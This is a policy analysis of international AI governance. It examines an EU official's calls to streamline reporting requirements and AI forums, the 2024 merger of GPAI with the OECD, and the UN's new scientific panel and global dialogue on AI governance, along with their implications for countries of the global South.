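In July 2025, a few minutes after asking for more follow-up, Heikkilä warned that the growing number of initiatives had multiplied monitoring and reporting requirements, which can burden developers. He suggested streamlining, though he thought twelve months was a short time to do it. He did not explain how governments could follow up more while requiring less monitoring and reporting.

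They can do both where the burden comes from repetition. The company in the example has one record of its pathogen test and one of the hospital attack, and it wastes effort rewriting them for different readers. For incidents, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* already proposes a shared format, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. In its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting* (2025), the Commission asked how the AI Act's reporting duty interacts with others, though the consultation concerned high-risk systems and not general-purpose models. In 2026 the G7's digital ministers said that France would start talks on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*.

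The OECD estimates that the questionnaire for the Hiroshima report takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That is a trivial burden for a company that can afford to train a model above the systemic-risk threshold, and whose main costs are the testing itself and complying with the law. A small company without a policy department may need much longer. Heikkilä's warning therefore applies mostly to smaller developers, whom the OECD most wants to attract with version 2.0. An optional question about the staff time and annual cost of compliance may eventually produce better figures.

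Measuring effectiveness is harder to reconcile with a lighter burden. Someone has to test whether a safeguard works, preferably someone outside the company with access to the model, and merging forms can't replace that testing. In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious candidate to do this for the most powerful models. Elsewhere, it would take independent auditors or public AI safety institutes, which would need funding.

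Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a less burdensome partial remedy on the July panel. Developers of the most powerful models would publish how they intend to manage extreme risks, then regularly report what they have done. Several governments could use the same document to see whether companies apply their measures, as Heikkilä had asked, though they would still be relying on the companies' own accounts. Governments would learn more about whether the measures work, without adding to everyone's paperwork, by checking a few developers thoroughly than by collecting unchecked reports from many. So far the Hiroshima Process has put more effort into recruiting participants than into checking what they report.

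## Whether there are too many international AI forums

Heikkilä worries about the number of AI forums as well as the reporting burden on developers. According to the IGF's captions, he said in June 2025 that there was "some call for streamlining" the events, initiatives and forums on AI governance, and that their multiplication might not be sustainable in the long run. He did not name any that should close or explain what problems their multiplication causes.

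For the Commission, the main drawback of having many forums is presumably the time they take up for its officials, who have another text to negotiate and check against EU law with each new forum.

He came closest to rejecting a forum at the end of the same session. Iida, the moderator, had just said he hoped the IGF would become a place to discuss AI governance too. An audience member then asked how AI governance compares with internet governance. Heikkilä disagreed with an argument he had recently heard, that internet governance suits AI because AI is on the internet. He said that robots and self-driving vehicles also use AI, and that many of the problems AI raises have no counterpart in internet governance. He thought AI governance could take some inspiration from internet governance, but no more.

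### How GPAI joined the OECD

Heikkilä cited one example of progress, which he called a partial step forward: GPAI joined with the OECD in July 2024. He welcomed this because the two organisations' expert groups had overlapped, and because he thought GPAI had a better sense of purpose and more impact with the support of the OECD's structures. He added that the EU, a founding member of GPAI, also takes part in all the OECD's key working groups on AI. Heikkilä is a member of the OECD's expert network, so he is well informed about the arrangement but not a neutral judge of it.

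*A new institution for governing AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank Brookings, supports his diagnosis. Canada and France had wanted GPAI to be an independent institution under their leadership, and centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw its working groups. Other members felt little ownership. They also found it nearly impossible to fund centres that belonged to another government, and uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes. Many experts thought they were there to shape policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce practical tools. GPAI produced little of use, and the OECD's own experts filled the gap with work such as a definition of AI and a way of classifying AI systems.

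The immediate reason for the change was that GPAI needed a new arrangement for its secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement due to end in December 2023, and GPAI's concept note (2024) records that talks on a new one failed. Members extended the old agreement by six months and considered moving the secretariat elsewhere, then decided in March 2024 to combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work. Their main aim was to keep GPAI running, and reducing the number of forums was at most a secondary one.

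The new partnership brought together all OECD and GPAI member countries on an equal footing, which raised GPAI's membership from 29 to 44. The six members outside the OECD take part in every decision, and the concept note envisaged that their nationals could also work in the secretariat. Decisions require consensus. Officials meet at least twice a year in a Plenary, which approves the work programme and admits new members. Ministers meet in a Council to set the general direction. A smaller Steering Group prepares decisions but does not make them. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups can join the discussions but have no say in the decisions.

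GPAI and the OECD also merged their networks of experts. GPAI had four working groups and the OECD had six, with the overlap that Heikkilä mentioned. For example, GPAI had a group on data governance and the OECD had one on data and privacy. A single OECD secretariat now supports the whole partnership. Countries outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, compared with the €54,000 that members had contributed to GPAI's old secretariat. OECD countries pay through the organisation's general budget.

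The merger was incomplete, though. The centres in Montreal and Paris, and a newer one in Tokyo, kept their national funding. They can still run projects outside the common programme under a related brand, after giving members three weeks to comment. If they do this often, some of the old duplication could return.

### What the enlarged partnership has done

Ministers held their first Council meeting under the new arrangement in Belgrade in December 2024. GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024) confirmed that the name would remain GPAI "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", so GPAI's purpose evidently took some time to become clearer. Ministers also looked forward to welcoming new members, including developing and emerging economies.

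The need for consensus soon caused difficulty. Somebody suggested that the declaration refer to the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Members were not fully aligned on this, according to GPAI's record of the meeting (2024), and the chair left the reference out. Including it would have been an easy way to connect two sets of principles, which is what people who complain about too many forums usually want.

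The Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, on the margins of India's AI Impact Summit, which spared ministers a separate trip. According to GPAI's summary (2026), it welcomed two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, and discussed projects that included:

- live data on computing capacity and investment in AI
- analysis of AI agents
- a wider and more usable Hiroshima reporting framework
- a toolkit to help governments make AI policy, which GPAI would develop together with countries outside the partnership
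- a study of AI in agriculture

This is a more definite programme than the old GPAI had, and Heikkilä was right that the overlap between experts and secretariats would shrink. But GPAI has a clearer purpose largely because it has taken on the OECD's, and much of the programme, such as the toolkit and the reporting framework, is work the OECD had already started or was running.

His claim about impact is harder to confirm. The New Delhi summary records ministers commending GPAI's accomplishments and growing influence, but gives no example of a government that changed a policy because of GPAI's work. The partnership's praise of itself is weak evidence, though it may well have such influence, since governments regularly borrow from the OECD.

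The joining of GPAI and the OECD is also weak evidence that other forums could combine. The two already shared a set of principles, a host organisation and most of their members. The G7 and the UN have much less in common, and neither would agree to be absorbed by the other.

Governments keep creating new bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several from the year after Heikkilä spoke. The ITU launched a commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States started Pax Silica, a group concerned with supply chains for AI, computer chips and rare earths, and the EU joined it in June 2026.

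Pax Silica does not duplicate GPAI, and the EU had good reasons to want a say in the supply of chips. Such cases make streamlining difficult, because each forum makes sense to the governments that start or join it and no government bears the whole burden of having too many. Older initiatives can be neglected as a result. When G7 leaders met at Évian that June, a few weeks after the OECD had updated the Hiroshima reporting framework, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

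### The UN's scientific panel and governance dialogue

At the IGF, Heikkilä also discussed an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. UN members had agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but neither existed yet. The EU followed the talks on them through its member states. Heikkilä considered the panel "quite a crucial component" of the compact. He did not want the dialogue to duplicate the many existing efforts, so he welcomed the plan to hold it alongside existing UN events.

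Two months later he got more or less what he wanted. The UN General Assembly resolution that set up both bodies, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gave the panel 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write an annual report that may inform but not prescribe policy. The dialogue lasts at most two days a year, alongside other UN meetings, and covers only non-military AI. Its subjects include whether different approaches to AI governance are interoperable and compatible, which is Heikkilä's concern.

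The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers kept to the format that Heikkilä had supported by holding it in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit and a long-standing UN forum on the information society. Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, according to the United Nations.

It is less clear whether they avoided duplication. The ITU had already held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva on 10 July 2025, the day Heikkilä spoke at the AI for Good summit. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) describes that event as also bringing ministers together with companies, academics and civil society. Holding meetings in the same week and venue saves delegations money, but it does not stop them from discussing the same topics at several meetings. The 2026 dialogue dealt with the opportunities of AI, unequal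 access to it, safety and human rights, all of which other forums also discuss.

The organisers did try to link these forums. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* lists connecting existing initiatives among the dialogue's aims, and the programme included a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues". In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one speaker thought the UN could be most useful as an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. Heikkilä would probably accept the UN in that role.

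Roberto Viola, the head of Heikkilä's department, spoke for the EU and its member states. In his speech, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he strongly supported the scientific panel and insisted that it work free of external pressure, which agrees with what Heikkilä had said a year earlier. Viola praised the dialogue as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members, but did not mention duplication or streamlining. His silence on these points does not show that the Commission has changed its mind, because an opening speech is a bad place to criticise the number of forums and the format had already met the EU's main demand.

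Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noticed that the panel's preliminary report covers many of the same issues as the separate International AI Safety Report, such as labour market disruption and the misuse of biology. The case for the panel is that its members come from all five UN regions and the General Assembly appoints them, so governments that had little to do with earlier reports may be more willing to trust this one. The overlap was a reason for Heikkilä to oppose the panel, but some duplication is worth accepting if it brings in people whom existing bodies have left out.

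### The states that belong to none of the smaller groups

In 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118 to none. Most of the 118 were in the global South. The count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, so these countries had a part in some international texts, but not in the smaller groups where governments had agreed much of the detail.

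Petri Myllymäki, a Finnish computer scientist who sat on the advisory body, argues in FCAI's *Even the digital world needs rules* that building AI for everyone has to be an inclusive process and that the UN is the natural choice for it. On this view, a campaign for fewer forums is dangerous because the UN dialogue is among the newest, which governments could most easily drop. Its loss would matter most to countries that have a seat in few other forums.

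The count weakens Heikkilä's argument less than it seems to. Another small group with the usual members would not help the 118 countries left out, and merging two existing groups would not hurt them. Having many forums can also hurt poor countries, whose foreign ministries may have only one or two people to follow AI. It matters which forums governments cut, and Heikkilä wanted to limit the UN dialogue, not abolish it.

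Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, who spoke on the same IGF panel as Heikkilä, was more concerned with power than with the number of meetings. He said a few companies in a few countries hold the real power over AI. He called for bringing countries of the global South to the "decision-making tables", according to Digital Watch's transcript of the session. He also wanted researchers in poorer countries to have the kind of computing power available in Silicon Valley. He said India offers its researchers advanced chips for less than a dollar an hour each, and asked whether other countries could have something similar.

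Singh observed that everybody says the same things at every forum and that the principles are largely settled. He did not defend the growing number of forums, but he wanted the UN process to turn the principles into action. His complaint is close to Heikkilä's, but his remedy is different. Fewer meetings would save officials' time, but they would not provide computers to people in poor countries.

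The Geneva dialogue suggests that Singh's priorities are widely shared. In the written consultations before it, governments were the only group to put building skills and institutions first, while most other groups put safety first. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress, neither of which a seat at the UN provides. But several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, and merging smaller groups would not have given them that chance.

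Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls consolidation premature and argues that a decentralised system is better suited to a complex new technology. The think tank's earlier analysis of GPAI similarly argues that small groups can act quickly and prepare wider agreements. The G7's early talks on AI, for instance, led to the OECD AI Principles. This is a good argument against a single world body for AI, which Heikkilä did not propose. The same analysis welcomed the joining of GPAI and the OECD, so supporting many forums is compatible with merging two that overlap.

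Heikkilä partly answered the worry about inclusion when he said the enlarged GPAI would take these discussions to a greater audience and membership. So far it has done so only modestly. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries besides the EU, two more than in 2024. The new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are not poor, and Senegal is still the only African member. At the rate of two countries in 19 months, GPAI would need more than 90 years to admit another 118 countries.

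The conditions for joining help to explain this. A country must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, have experts to nominate and pay an annual fee of €20,000, and every existing member must agree to its admission. Few governments would struggle to pay the fee, but a lack of experts is a real obstacle. The merger with the OECD also reduced the weight of the six non-OECD countries already in GPAI, from about a fifth of the membership to about a seventh. They can still block a decision, but they need far more allies to set the agenda.

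GPAI can work with countries that are not members. Russo told the IGF that the OECD was planning workshops on the policy toolkit in several regions, including one with Southeast Asian countries. The workshops would give non-members practical help and some influence over the toolkit, but no part in GPAI's decisions.

The UN dialogue remains the broader forum, but its future is uncertain. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, and can then decide whether to continue the dialogue. Few AI forums have a set date for such a decision, and the EU could use the review to say whether it still thinks there are too many forums.
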